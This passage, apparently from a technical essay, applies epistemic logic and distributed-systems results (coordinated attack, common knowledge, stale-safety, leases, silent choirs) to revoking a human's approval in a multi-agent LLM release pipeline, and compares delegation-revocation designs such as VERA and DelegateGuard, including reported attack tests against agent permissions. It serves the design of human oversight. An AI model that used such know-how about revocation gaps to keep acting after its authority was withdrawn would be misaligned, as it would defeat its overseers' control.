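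The requirement that P eventually learns of a revocation does not come from Moses's principle, since it restricts no action, so a designer has to specify it separately. Otherwise a pipeline that never publishes, reports or switches would satisfy the whole specification, even if nobody ever told P anything. The formula is also weak because it sets no deadline. On the unlucky morning, P learned of the revocation at 10:28, which satisfied the formula even though the build went live two minutes later.

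The rule about O's report follows from the order of actions. Suppose P may stand down only if H has revoked, and O may report "stopped" only after P has stood down. If agents remember what they have done, P still knows of the revocation after standing down. By the principle, O must know that P has stood down when O reports, so O must also know that P knows of the revocation. Moses proves this for any number of agents acting in a fixed order, provided that their actions are conscious and the original condition is a stable fact. Each further agent adds another K to the front of the formula.

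An acknowledgement from P would give O this knowledge, but it would not justify the word "stopped". If P had confirmed at 10:29 that it had read the revocation, O could have sent its report at once and satisfied the formula. S would still have deployed the build at 10:30. H wants to hear that build 7 can no longer go live, so the formula should be □(report_O → K_O(build 7 cannot go live)).

Zhu and Wang design a check for this stronger claim with three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence establishes that the withdrawn authority can cause no new effects. "Not quiescent" means the evidence identifies something still active or not accounted for, and "indeterminate" means it establishes neither. Likewise, O can know that the build is stopped, know that it isn't, or know neither. In Zhu and Wang's check, a timeout, a majority vote or an agent's own assurance cannot change either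 of the other verdicts to "quiescent". If a remote service offers no reliable way to list its pending work or block its effects, the verdict has to remain "indeterminate".

Agents that must switch together need to know much more. Suppose T and P must move from build 7 to build 8 at exactly the same moment, and only on H's instruction. T must know of the instruction when it switches. P can switch only when T does, so T's knowledge is also a condition for P's switch, and P must know that T knows. T can likewise switch only when P does, so T must know that P knows that T knows. Moses extends this reasoning by induction to prove that the instruction must be common knowledge, which the agents cannot achieve if messages may get lost.

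Many designers who ask for a simultaneous switch need only an order of events. If the danger is that T tests one build while P publishes another, neither should start on build 8 until both have stopped using build 7. O can ensure this by waiting for both to confirm that they have stopped before it sends out build 8. O must therefore know that both have stopped, but this does not require common knowledge.

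### Knowing that an approval is live and not knowing that it isn't

The rule "publish only if you know that the approval is live" requires K_P live, while "publish unless you know that H has revoked it" requires only ¬K_P revoked, where ¬ means "not". Designers may be tempted to replace the first rule with the second, which sounds like a more practical version of it, by writing an instruction such as "stop if you hear that H has changed their mind".

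The difference shows up in two runs that P cannot tell apart at 10:20. In both, H approves build 7 at 10:00 and P has O's note. In the first, H never revokes the approval. In the second, H revokes it at 10:17, but the message doesn't reach P until after the build has gone live.

| P's rule at 10:20 | H never revokes | H revokes at 10:17, message delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only if P knows the approval is live | P holds back a good release | P holds back, and no harm follows |
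| Publish unless P knows H has revoked | the good release goes out | the build goes live without an approval |

In the delayed run, P does not know of the revocation, so it can publish without breaking the second rule, and the harm follows. The first rule prevents this but also blocks the good release, because P cannot tell the two runs apart.

The second rule is fragile in other ways because ignorance satisfies it. If an attacker blocks H's message, P is still free to publish. If a summary omits the revocation, P can publish to the second group of customers at 11:00. Under the first rule, losing information can remove P's permission to publish but never grant it.

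*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) uses the same distinction for single agents. A claim is entailed if it is true in every state that fits what the agent has observed, refuted if it is false in every such state, and open otherwise. At 10:20, "the approval is live" is open for P. The first rule lets P act only on an entailed claim, while the second also lets it act on an open one. Under the paper's rule, an agent may act on an open claim if the user has settled the question or the agent has disclosed its doubt while the action can still be undone.

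A release that S could withdraw before any customer received it might count as one that can be undone. Otherwise P would have to ask H. But H's answer takes time to arrive, so it only establishes that the approval was live when H wrote the answer. The designer therefore has to decide how old such evidence may be.

### How old the evidence may be

Krishnan, Niu and colleagues (2008), in *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing*, worked out a precise way to set such a limit. In their system, a central server records who belongs to a group, and each member's computer keeps a copy that it refreshes from time to time. If an administrator removes a member just after a refresh, the member's computer will go on opening the group's files until the next one. The authors consider it impractical to eliminate this kind of delay, so they define when it is acceptable to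 act on old information:

- **Weak stale-safety.** A refresh has confirmed that the action was authorised, either before or after the request for it. If there have been any refreshes since the request, they all confirmed it too.
- **Strong stale-safety.** At least one refresh has taken place after the request and before the action, and every refresh in that period confirmed the authorisation.

Each property also has a "timely" version, which limits the time since the confirmation and the time since the request.

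To apply these to build 7, suppose the company lets S read the entries in the approval service A. P's call at 10:20 is the request, S's deployment at 10:30 is the action, and reading A's entry is the refresh.

| Rule for S | When S reads A's entry | What the entry shows | Does build 7 go live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10:15 | live | yes |
| Strong | 10:22 | live | yes |
| Strong, with a reading at most two minutes old | 10:28 | revoked | no |

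Strong stale-safety alone is therefore not enough when jobs wait in a queue. S can check after the request, as the rule requires, and then rely on that check to deploy eight minutes later. The time limit catches H's revocation. A limit on the age of the request would also have worked. If S refused any request more than five minutes old, P would have had to ask again.

Stated in terms of knowledge, the timely rule replaces a condition that S cannot know with one that it can:

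**□(deploy_S → K_S(the approval was live at some moment in the last two minutes)).**

"The approval was live at 10:28" is a stable fact, so S can learn it from a dated entry and continue to know it. S also needs an accurate clock to tell that 10:28 was at most two minutes ago. A revocation by H in the last two minutes can still come too late, and the designer has to accept this explicitly.

Krishnan and colleagues recommend different rules for different actions. Weak stale-safety can be reasonable for reading, because it lets people work offline and at worst they keep seeing files they were once entitled to see. It is riskier for actions that change something. In their example, a removed member whose computer hasn't yet received the removal adds malicious code, and other members run it before anyone can undo the change. Publishing software also changes something, so a release pipeline should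 use the strong property with a time limit.

In their own design, each computer may use its stored permissions only a fixed number of times before it must refresh them. A language-model agent without a reliable clock could follow a similar rule instead, rereading A's entry after every ten tool calls. This limits how much the agent can do on old information, but not how old the information becomes, because the agent may sit idle for hours between calls.

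### A revocation has to name its target

So far "revoked" has meant that H withdrew the approval of build 7. Now suppose that H has approved builds 7 and 8, and P receives the message "I withdraw my approval". P's local state is compatible with a run in which H meant build 7 and one in which H meant build 8. P knows that H has revoked one of the two approvals but doesn't know which. We can't fairly require P to know that H revoked the approval of build 7, because the message doesn't identify the build. P could stop both builds to be safe, but it would also stop one that H still wants.

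A message that names the build would solve this problem, but the target is harder to name when people withdraw permissions that agents have passed on to each other. Suppose the company has a second orchestrator, Q, which handles urgent fixes. H has authorised both orchestrators, each of them has authorised P to publish, and P has authorised U, an agent that uploads files.

```
      H
     / \
    v   v
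    O   Q
     \ /
      v
      P
      |
      v
      U
```

If O withdraws its delegation to P, "P's permission is revoked" is the wrong message, because P still has permission from Q. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, argue that a revocation should name the delegation, which is an edge (an arrow) in a graph like this one. Let G be the graph and e the withdrawn edge, and write reach(G) for the set of agents that one can reach from the root, here H, by following the arrows. The agents that lose their authority are then

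**reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e}),**

where ∖ means "without". These are the agents that depended on e for every path from the root. Finding them takes one search of the graph with e and another without it.

| Withdrawn | Agents that lose authority under VERA | Agents lost if P's whole subtree goes |
|---|---|---|
| O → P | none | P and U |
| Q → P | none | P and U |
| both together | P and U | P and U |
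| P → U | U | not applicable |

A system must not handle simultaneous revocations one at a time against the original graph. When both of P's delegations are withdrawn, P and U lose every path to H. Neither withdrawal alone removes anyone, though, so combining the separate results gives an empty set. When Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on random graphs, it missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals they sampled.

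Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had received authority from more than one other agent. They then tested 320 withdrawals that left an agent with another source of authority. In all 320, VERA preserved the shared agent, while revoking the subtree removed it. This follows from the definitions, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software computes them correctly. The workloads were artificial, so they don't establish how often shared agents occur in practice.

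VERA assumes that any one path is enough. If the company required both orchestrators to authorise P, withdrawing either delegation should stop P, and the formula would be wrong. The formula also determines which agents keep their authority, which is not quite the same as which jobs may continue. Suppose P queued build 7 on O's authority, and O then withdraws its delegation. P is still authorised through Q, but Q never asked for build 7. Zhu and Wang point out that deleting a shared worker would stop legitimate work, while keeping it could let a job that began under the withdrawn authority continue just because the other authority remains. They solve this by recording which authority each job relies on. If that authority is withdrawn, the job may continue only if a new authorisation decision moves it to another sufficient source without changing what the job does.

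*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach. It gives each agent a capability, which is an unforgeable record of what the agent may do, for what purpose, with which data and where it may send the results. An agent can pass on a narrower capability but never a broader one, and each capability derives from at most one other. Revoking a capability also revokes everything derived from it. A program outside the language model checks every action and refuses it if any capability in the chain above has been revoked. The design is meant to handle cases such as a worker that resumes after somebody has cancelled the orchestrator's task.

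Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this on five such cancelled tasks. A fixed list of permitted destinations let all five workers proceed because the destinations were still on it, while DelegateGuard refused all five. This result depends on DelegateGuard monitoring every action. Except for revocation, its protection also depends on a sensible initial grant. When the researchers added one unnecessary external destination to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although attempts to use revoked authority still failed.

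The two systems differ less than "one edge" and "a whole subtree" suggest, because VERA's graph connects agents and DelegateGuard's tree connects capabilities. DelegateGuard's definitions don't prevent P from holding one capability from O and another from Q. If O revokes its capability, P keeps the one from Q, but the program refuses any action that P attempts under O's. That is the right result for build 7. U keeps its authority under VERA because a path through Q remains, but under DelegateGuard it loses any capability that P derived from O's and has to wait until P issues a new one from Q's. This interrupts some legitimate work but makes clear which authority U is using.

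They also require different knowledge. To refuse an action in DelegateGuard, the checking program needs to know only that somebody has revoked one capability in the chain, and it keeps the table of capabilities itself. To conclude under VERA that P has lost its authority, a service must know that O has withdrawn its delegation and that no other path to P remains. A service might see no other path only because someone left one out, so Liu and colleagues have the organisation responsible for each agent sign a complete list of the delegations that the agent has accepted. In their tests, the checker caught all 40 attempts to hide a delegation. They leave the delivery of revocations to other software, so a service that has not yet received O's withdrawal will still compute that O's delegation to P is valid, which is correct given what it has seen.

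## What message passing cannot guarantee

A revocation may arrive late or not at all. Measures such as sending it twice, asking for a reply and confirming the reply help meet some requirements but not others. Theorems from the 1980s show which requirements these measures can help meet, and the theorems hold for every protocol, however capable the agents are.

### Two generals and a switch to build 8

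The oldest of these results concerns the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026), in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, call it the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no initial plan and can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or captured. In Halpern and Moses's version, the generals still cannot attack even though the messenger gets through every time that night.

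The simultaneous switch from build 7 to build 8 is the same problem. Suppose T has H's instruction to switch and must arrange with P to do it at exactly 11:00. Either both switch at 11:00 or neither does, and neither may switch unless H has given the instruction. Messages between them can get lost. We assume their clocks agree perfectly, which makes the problem easier.

Suppose a protocol has both agents switch after three messages arrive: T's proposal, P's confirmation, and T's receipt for the confirmation. The proof removes these messages one at a time, starting with the last to arrive.

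| Messages that arrive by 11:00 | Who cannot tell if the last one was lost? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| proposal, confirmation, receipt | T, which sent the receipt | both also switch if the receipt is lost |
| proposal, confirmation | P, which sent the confirmation | both also switch if the confirmation is lost |
| proposal | T, which sent the proposal | both also switch if the proposal is lost |
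| none | | P switches without having heard anything |

In the top row, T sends the receipt and receives nothing more before 11:00, so its local state at 11:00 is the same whether or not the receipt arrived. If T switches when the receipt arrives, it therefore also switches when the receipt is lost, and P must switch in that run too, because neither agent may switch alone. The receipt is therefore unnecessary, and the same reasoning applies to P's confirmation and then to T's proposal, which leaves a run in which P switches at 11:00 after receiving nothing. But P also receives nothing in a run where H never gave the instruction, so it would switch there too, which breaks the rule.

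The same argument works for any number of deliveries. If a protocol has a run in which both agents switch after some number of deliveries, the argument produces a run with fewer deliveries in which they also switch, and eventually one with none. An agent that misses a message may send different messages afterwards, but the proof uses a run in which those are lost too, so the other agent never notices. In a correct protocol, therefore, neither agent ever switches.

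A language model's random choices don't remove this limit if the guarantee must be certain. The same argument applies if we count each agent's random choices as part of its local state, keep them the same from run to run, and remove messages as before.

### Common knowledge does not arrive by message

Moses's principle implies that agents can switch at the same moment only if the instruction is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also prove that whenever T and P switch under a correct protocol, it is common knowledge between them that both are switching.

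They then prove that messages cannot supply common knowledge. Take any run r and time t, and let r⁻ be a run that starts the same way and has the same clock readings, but in which no message has arrived by t. For a group of two or more agents and any fact φ:

**C φ holds at (r, t) if and only if C φ holds at (r⁻, t).**

A day of successful messages gives agents no more common knowledge than a day of silence would. Agents who share a clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but they need no message for that.

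The proof again removes the last delivery. Its only assumption about the channel is that an agent that has received nothing for a while cannot rule out that the others have received nothing in that time either. This holds if messages can get lost, and also if every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long, because a late message looks like a lost one until it arrives. So replacing an unreliable connection with a queue that never drops messages helps a good deal, but it does not give the agents common knowledge.

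A time limit on delivery does not guarantee common knowledge either. Suppose O's message to P arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and both agents know this. One second after sending, O knows that P has the message. P can't tell which delay occurred, so O may have only just sent the message, and P must wait a second after receiving it to be sure that O knows. Since P may have received the message a second late, O must wait until two seconds after sending to know that P knows that O knows that P has the message. Each further level of this kind takes another second, so the agents never reach common knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, point out that the same is true however short the delay, even if the limit is one nanosecond.

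If the agents share a clock and O's message states when it was sent, everyone knows that the message has arrived by one second after that time, and at that moment it becomes common knowledge that O sent it. The clock matters because common knowledge has to begin for everyone at once. If one member of a group knows that a fact is common knowledge, then every member does, so all their local states must change at the same instant. Real clocks and delivery times are always slightly uncertain, and Halpern and Moses prove that under such uncertainty, however small, no new fact ever becomes common knowledge. Practical systems therefore never strictly achieve new common knowledge, but they can get close enough for many purposes, as the next section explains.

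Fagin and colleagues show that common knowledge is unattainable even when it doesn't require agents to learn infinitely many facts. If each agent has only finitely many possible local states, as any agent with a fixed context window and limited storage does, then common knowledge is equivalent to E^k for some large enough k, but the agents can't reach that level.

### What another round of feedback adds

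*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, the July 2026 paper that derives group knowledge from the way agents are connected, makes a more hopeful claim about agents that send feedback to each other. Each round, it says, "refines mutual knowledge toward common knowledge", at a cost proportional to the number of rounds. (Mutual knowledge is its name for E.)

Passing messages refines what agents know if the messages arrive. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum give an exact account of this for agents that work in rounds, remember everything and send each other everything they know. Every agent starts at level 0 and moves to level k + 1 when its messages show that all the agents have reached level k. They prove that an agent at level n knows E^(n−1) of the starting facts but not E^n. Every agent gains one level in a round where all messages arrive, but a round with lost messages may add nothing.

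Successful rounds of messages raise the level of E that the group reaches, but bring it no closer to C. If a line joins any two points that some agent cannot tell apart, E^k holds when the fact is true at every point within k steps. Each successful round moves the nearest point where H has not revoked one step further away. Common knowledge requires that no such point be reachable in any number of steps, and one always is. Even after a thousand successful rounds, the group has common knowledge only of what it would have had without any.

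The paper itself cites the impossibility result, and it doesn't prove the claim about feedback. Under its definitions, an agent observes only the current values on its incoming connections. When a routine message replaces an acknowledgement, a level of knowledge can therefore be lost, unless the agent remembers the acknowledgement or the new message repeats it.

Whether another round of messages is useful depends on what the agents have to do. Halpern and Moses use a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads to show that for any k, some task requires k levels of knowledge. O's report that P knows of the revocation requires K_O K_P, which a single acknowledgement provides, so further confirmations are unnecessary. No number of rounds can guarantee a simultaneous switch, but more rounds reduce the risk that the agents act differently. In the best protocol for R rounds, one agent picks a random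 threshold between 1 and R and includes it in its messages. At the end, an agent acts only if it knows the threshold and its level has reached it. The agents' levels never differ by more than one, so they act differently only if their levels differ and the threshold equals the higher one.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that this cannot be improved. If an adversary chooses which messages get lost but can't see the random threshold, the worst-case chance of disagreement is at least 1/R under any protocol that always acts when everyone is ready and every message arrives. Ten rounds leave a 10% chance, and getting down to 1% takes a hundred rounds. That is slow for language-model agents, whose rounds can each take many seconds.

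### Knowledge of a remote event needs a chain of messages

Most safety requirements concern simpler knowledge than this, such as whether S knows that H has revoked. Chandy and Misra worked out what it takes to gain such knowledge in *How Processes Learn*, a paper from the mid-1980s. They define a process chain as a sequence of events in which each event either precedes the next in the same component's history or is the sending of a message whose receipt is the next event. On the unlucky morning, a chain ran from H's revocation at 10:24 through O at 10:26 and P at 10:28 to S at 10:31.

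Their theorem is that remote knowledge requires such a chain. S can learn that H has revoked only through a chain of messages, sent after H revoked, that links the revocation to S. If the revocation is not in S's causal past (the events that could have influenced S so far), we can delete it from the run, along with everything that depended on it. The remaining events still form a possible run, because none of them needed a deleted one. S has the same local state in this run, but H has not revoked, so S did not know about the revocation in the original run.

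For nested knowledge, the chain must pass through the agents in the right order. For O to know that P knows of the revocation, a chain must lead from the revocation to P and then from P to O. O's own message to P is not enough, even if it arrived promptly. A chain makes knowledge possible but does not guarantee it. If the software summarises P's context and drops the revocation before P writes to S, there is still a chain from H to S, but it doesn't carry the news of the revocation.

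The theorem assumes a model without time, and Chandy and Misra note that most of their results no longer apply once time is added. An agent with a clock and a known limit on delays can learn from not receiving a message, as P did in the example where news of a revocation always arrived within five minutes. A designer who removes acknowledgements to reduce the number of messages needs such a limit in their place.

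Two of their applications address what H wants to know after revoking, which is whether all the work has stopped and whether a silent agent has crashed. They show that any method for detecting that the work has stopped can need at least as many extra messages as the work used. A pipeline whose agents exchanged 500 messages over build 7 may therefore need another 500 to establish that nothing is still running. Without time limits, the other agents can never know whether a silent agent has crashed, since a crashed agent sends nothing and a slow one may not have sent anything yet.

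### Why P can know only that the approval was live

The same paper has a less familiar theorem about losing knowledge. If P knows that H's approval is live and H later revokes it, a chain of messages must have run from P to H between those two points.

In the release pipeline, H can revoke the approval at any moment without waiting for P, so P never knows that the approval is live while H can still revoke it. The earlier pair of runs that P couldn't distinguish showed this for 10:20. The theorem extends the result to every moment and every protocol that runs over asynchronous channels, which have no limit on delay, so P can't gain this knowledge by checking the approval service A more often.

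The theorem also shows that P could know an approval was live if H gave up the power to revoke it alone. To withdraw the approval, H would ask P to release it, and the revocation would take effect only when P's answer came back. Until it answered, P would know that the approval was live. But if P crashed or lost its connection, H could not revoke at all, and H could never be sure that P had crashed. This makes the scheme a poor way to stop a faulty release. A lease is the usual compromise, because it expires without an answer from anyone.

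P can still know about the past. If A's reply shows that the approval was live at 10:23, H's revocation a minute later doesn't make that false. This is why the timely version of stale-safety requires only that the approval was live recently.

Chandy and Misra add that an agent can't track a remote fact exactly as it changes. The agent must be unsure of the fact at the moment of change, and whoever changes the fact must know that the agent is unsure. So when H revokes, H is in a position to know that P can't be certain either way. A person who presses "revoke" and then assumes that the agents are up to date is overlooking this consequence of the design.

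### The four requirements again

The table shows what each of the four requirements needs from the channels. Here, a message "arrives" when it enters the agent's context. We assume that all components keep running, that agents remember what they have received, and that H can revoke at any moment without consulting P.

| Requirement | Messages can get lost | Every message arrives, with no time limit | Every message arrives within a known limit, and all agents share an exact clock |
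|---|---|---|---|
| P publishes only if P knows the approval is live | P never publishes | P never publishes | P never publishes, unless H must give notice before a revocation takes effect |
| After a revocation, P eventually knows of it | not guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed, with a deadline |
| O reports "stopped" only if O knows that P knows of the revocation | possible once P's reply arrives, which may never happen | possible once P's reply arrives | possible without a reply, once the limit has passed |
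| T and P switch to build 8 at the same moment | they never switch | they never switch | possible, at an agreed time after the limit has passed |

"Never" here describes what a correct pipeline does. A pipeline that publishes nothing satisfies the first requirement, so a specification should also require the pipeline to publish something in the ordinary case. Adding this requirement exposes the conflict, and the designer has to choose between weakening the condition and giving H less freedom.

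No protocol can tell P about the revocation in a run where every message to P is lost. Of the guarantees considered here, this one needs the weakest assumption, which is that the channel cannot lose every message in an endless series of attempts. O can then keep sending until P replies. Most networks behave this way as long as the machines stay on.

O's report is safe in all three columns because O can wait. O can also meet the stronger requirement of knowing that build 7 cannot go live, but then the chain has to start at S. A reply from S that it has deleted the job and will refuse any new request for build 7 would be enough, provided that the build can reach customers only through S.

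Halpern and Moses prove that the switch remains impossible without the demand for simultaneity if messages can get lost and the agents may not move without communicating. The weaker rule requires only that if either T or P moves to build 8, the other eventually follows. Whoever moves first has to be sure that the other will follow, however many later messages are lost, and removing deliveries one at a time leads to the same contradiction as before. If every message eventually arrives, the weaker rule is easy to satisfy, because T can send the instruction and switch.

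By contrast, if O waits for both agents to stop using build 7 before it sends out build 8, the switch is safe even when messages get lost. But this doesn't guarantee that either agent will reach build 8. If a confirmation is lost, both agents may sit idle until O asks again, though neither will release the wrong build.

### Agreement without simultaneity

Databases agree on their contents and people meet for lunch, even though these results seem to rule such agreement out. Halpern and Moses's main answer to this apparent paradox is that only exactly simultaneous coordination requires common knowledge, and most agreement is not exactly simultaneous.

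Raft is a widely used protocol for keeping several copies of a record consistent. Suppose the approval service A uses it to run on three servers, one of which is the leader. H's revocation goes to the leader, which adds it to its log and sends it to the other two. As soon as one of them confirms, two of the three servers have the entry, and the leader treats it as final. A later leader would need votes from a majority, and servers don't vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own, so the entry survives even if the first leader then crashes. The third server may receive the entry a second or an hour later.

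| | Simultaneous switch | Raft |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents must share | the moment of action | the order and content of the log |
| May one learn the outcome before another? | no | yes |
| What happens when messages get lost | no correct protocol ever acts | the servers may stop making progress, but final entries do not conflict |

If messages can take arbitrarily long and even one server may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the servers will ever reach a decision. Raft keeps the log consistent even then, but relies on reasonably prompt messages between a majority of the servers to make progress. This tradeoff usually suits approvals, since a delay is better than two conflicting records.

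Agreement among A's servers ensures that there is one official answer to whether H has revoked, but P still has to fetch that answer. A pipeline could therefore run its approval service on flawless consensus software and still release build 7 at 10:30.

Fagin and colleagues describe another way out of the paradox by modeling time more coarsely. Suppose the software runs agents in rounds, and no agent ever receives a message that belongs to a different round. In real time, the agents finish each round at different moments, but none of them ever observes anything that contradicts the assumption that they all finish together. Halpern and Moses call this assumption internally consistent, and the agents can then safely act as if a round's announcements were common knowledge. This safety doesn't extend to interactions with observers outside the model. If S puts builds live by the wall clock while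 some agents are still finishing the round, customers can see that the agents didn't all finish together.

The theorems also allow an agent to refuse. The only correct solution to the generals' problem is never to attack, which requires no messages. Similarly, P can always decline to publish, whatever it doesn't know. This protects customers only if nothing happens when messages fail. On the morning of build 7, however, P had made its call at 10:20, and S was then going to deploy unless a cancellation reached it in time. If S had instead needed a fresh go-ahead at 10:30, a lost or late message would have held back the release.

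## Weaker guarantees from time limits and probability

If messages may get lost, T and P can't be certain of switching to build 8 at exactly the same moment. But H may not need that guarantee. A gap of a few seconds might do no harm, and H might accept a small chance that only one of them switches. These weaker requirements allow new protocols, as long as the designer can rely on some fact about delays, clocks or the odds of losing a message.

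### Three substitutes for common knowledge

Halpern and Moses describe common knowledge of φ as a state X of the group that satisfies

**X ≡ E(φ ∧ X).**

In this state everyone knows φ, and everyone also knows that the group is in the state. (The equation has several solutions, and common knowledge is the weakest of them.) They then replace E, "everyone knows", with conditions that are easier to meet:

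- **Common knowledge within a window, C^ε.** Some interval of ε seconds includes the present moment, and each agent knows φ at some point in that interval.
- **Eventual common knowledge, C^◇.** Each agent knows φ at some time during the run.
- **Timestamped common knowledge, C^T.** Each agent knows φ when its own clock reads T.

Suppose a channel delivers each of O's messages to both T and P between one and four seconds after O sends it. When P reads "switch to build 8", it knows that T reads the same message at most three seconds earlier or later, and T knows the same about P. If each agent switches on reading the message, they switch within three seconds of each other. A queue that delivers every message but has no time limit supports only eventual common knowledge. Both agents eventually switch, but one may switch an hour after the other.

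O can narrow the gap by writing "switch at 11:00" into a message that is certain to arrive before then. If the agents' clocks differ by at most two seconds, they switch within two seconds of each other, even if one read the message ten minutes before the other. Halpern and Moses prove that knowledge stamped 11:00 amounts to ordinary common knowledge if the clocks agree perfectly, and to C^ε if they differ by at most ε. If every clock is only guaranteed to read 11:00 at some time, the stamped knowledge still implies eventual common knowledge. Agents that work in rounds can use a stamp such as "the start of round 3" instead of a time of day.

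If a fact can change during a window, the agents could each know at one point in the window that it is true and at another that it is false. For example, the approval might be live at the start of the window and revoked by the end. Designers should therefore use these notions for stable facts, such as "O gave the order at 10:40".

Messages that may get lost can't produce windowed or eventual common knowledge unless it would also have arisen with no messages at all. Halpern and Moses give a useful example of this exception, in which two agents have synchronized clocks. Each sends the other "OK" at minute 0, and again at each later minute k if it has received k OKs by then. If an OK fails to arrive in time, the agent that missed it sends nothing at the next minute, so the other agent finds out at most a minute later. The fact that a message has failed to arrive on time therefore becomes common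 knowledge within a one-minute window, even though the channel may lose every message. With this protocol, T and P can guarantee that they stop within a minute of each other, although they can't guarantee that they start together over such a channel.

### Common knowledge tied to events

Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) argue in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that the original definition of common knowledge is too strict because it requires everyone to gain common knowledge at the same instant. Small variations in internet delay therefore mean that nothing new in an online video meeting ever becomes common knowledge, although everyone can sensibly behave as if it had.

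Their definition ties each agent's knowledge to an event in its own history. For O the event might be sending an instruction, and for P it might be reading it. When O sends the instruction, it knows that P will know, on reading it, that O knew φ when sending it, and so on without end. Formally, for each agent i they choose an event ψ_i that i can recognise, and replace K_i φ with "ψ_i happens at some time in this run, and i knows φ whenever it does". Where knowledge doesn't change over time, the new definition agrees with the old one.

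They also work out when communication produces this kind of common knowledge. Suppose a fact holds throughout any run in which O sends the instruction, as "O sends P this instruction at some time" does. The fact is common knowledge between O as it sends and P as it reads if and only if sending and reading co-occur, meaning that every run contains both or neither. Guaranteed delivery is enough, however slow it is. In one of their examples, a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver a note. If the pigeon might not arrive, the events don't co-occur, so the fact isn't common knowledge of this kind even in runs where the pigeon does arrive.

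They show the practical difference with two generals who want to attack at sundown. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours. Each general needs at least an hour to prepare, and neither has an accurate clock. If they wait for ordinary common knowledge, sundown will come before they have it. If the first general starts preparing when the emissary leaves and the second starts when the emissary arrives, both will be ready in time.

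The impossibility results still hold. The generals succeed because the emissary always arrives and both generals can see the sunset. The new definition is best understood as a more accurate description of what a reliable queue already provides. It doesn't let P know that H's approval is live.

### Learning from the passage of time

Suppose T may start on build 8 only after P has stopped using build 7. If messages can take arbitrarily long, T has to wait for a chain of messages that starts at P. Ben-Zvi and Moses show in *Beyond Lamport's happened-before* that a limit on delivery times removes this need, because an agent can then infer from the passage of time that a remote event has happened, without receiving confirmation.

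For example, O orders P to stop at 10:40, over a channel that takes at most five minutes. O also tells T when it sent the order. If P always stops as soon as it reads such an order, T knows at 10:45 that P has stopped, although nobody has heard from P. Ben-Zvi and Moses call this pattern a centipede. Its body is a chain of messages to the agent that acts last, here from O to T. Its legs are messages with guaranteed delivery times to the agents that must act earlier, here O's order to P. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) identifies such patterns as minimal requirements for certain kinds of coordination. A designer who finds neither a centipede nor a chain of confirmations in a pipeline therefore has reason to doubt that the order of events is safe.

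T sometimes does not need a clock. If O's order reaches P in at most 5 seconds, and a message that O sends to T at the same time takes at least 30, then T knows on reading its message that P has had the order for at least 25 seconds. *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality* (2017) studies coordination among agents that have no clocks or timers and rely only on the events they observe and known limits on delays. This approach suits language models, and a designer can create the minimum delay by having ordinary software hold back the message to T.

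### What silence can tell an agent

With a time limit, an agent can also learn from not receiving a message. *Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) sets out three rules for this, which depend on what can fail. Suppose O must tell P of any revocation, and P has heard nothing for as long as such a message could take to arrive.

- **Nothing fails.** P knows that there was no revocation for O to report.
- **O may crash.** P knows only that there was no revocation or that something has failed.
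- **At most f components may crash, and f + 1 of them must each report revocations to P.** If all f + 1 are silent, at least one of them is working, so P knows that there was no revocation to report.

To use the last rule with f = 1, H could send revocations to both O and the approval service A, each of which would have to warn P. The messages themselves must not get lost. P still learns only about the past because it has to wait out the longest possible delivery time, as *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (2012) explains.

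Goren and Moses also prove that the extra component is necessary for learning another component's starting value from silence. As *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) summarises the theorem, in a run without failures, a component that receives no chain of messages from the source can learn the value only if there is a round in which f + 1 components that did receive such a chain send it nothing. Goren and Moses call these components a silent choir. A pipeline in which only O reports to P has a choir of one, which is too small if O may crash. A bigger choir isn't always enough, because silence carries no information if the components would have been silent anyway.

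Silence can save a lot of time. In the atomic commitment problem, several databases must either all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. For n databases of which f may crash, the fewest possible messages in the ordinary case is n + f − 1. The best earlier protocol to achieve this minimum took n + 2f rounds, while Goren and Moses's protocol achieves it in three. With ten databases and two possible crashes, that means 3 rounds instead of 14.

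In a release pipeline, though, P may publish because the assumptions have failed. If a network fault cuts off both O and A, P receives no message, concludes that H has not revoked the approval, and publishes. It is safer to have P stop when it receives no message.

### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires at a set time unless renewed. The issuer revokes it by not renewing it. When the time runs out, P knows without receiving a message that its permission has expired, though it may not know whether H revoked the approval or the connection failed.

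Suppose A issues 60-second leases for build 7 and writes the expiry time into each one. Every clock is within two seconds of true time. Let A's clock be a seconds ahead when it issues a lease at true time t, and let P's clock be b seconds ahead, where negative numbers mean that a clock is behind. A writes the expiry time t + a + 60. P stops when its own clock shows that time, which happens at true time

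**t + 60 + a − b.**

Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so P stops using the lease between 56 and 64 seconds after issue. The worst case, 64 seconds, occurs when A's clock is two seconds fast and P's is two seconds slow. If that is too long, P can stop four seconds before the written expiry time, which is between 52 and 60 seconds after issue.

On the morning of build 7, H revoked the approval at 10:24. If S had required a valid lease to deploy, and A had issued the last one just before 10:24, S could not have used it after 10:25:04. The deployment at 10:30 would have failed, even though P didn't read the revocation until 10:28. A lease that covered only P's call at 10:20 would not have prevented the deployment, because S deployed ten minutes later. The next section covers Santos-Grueiro's expiring grants, which also work only once.

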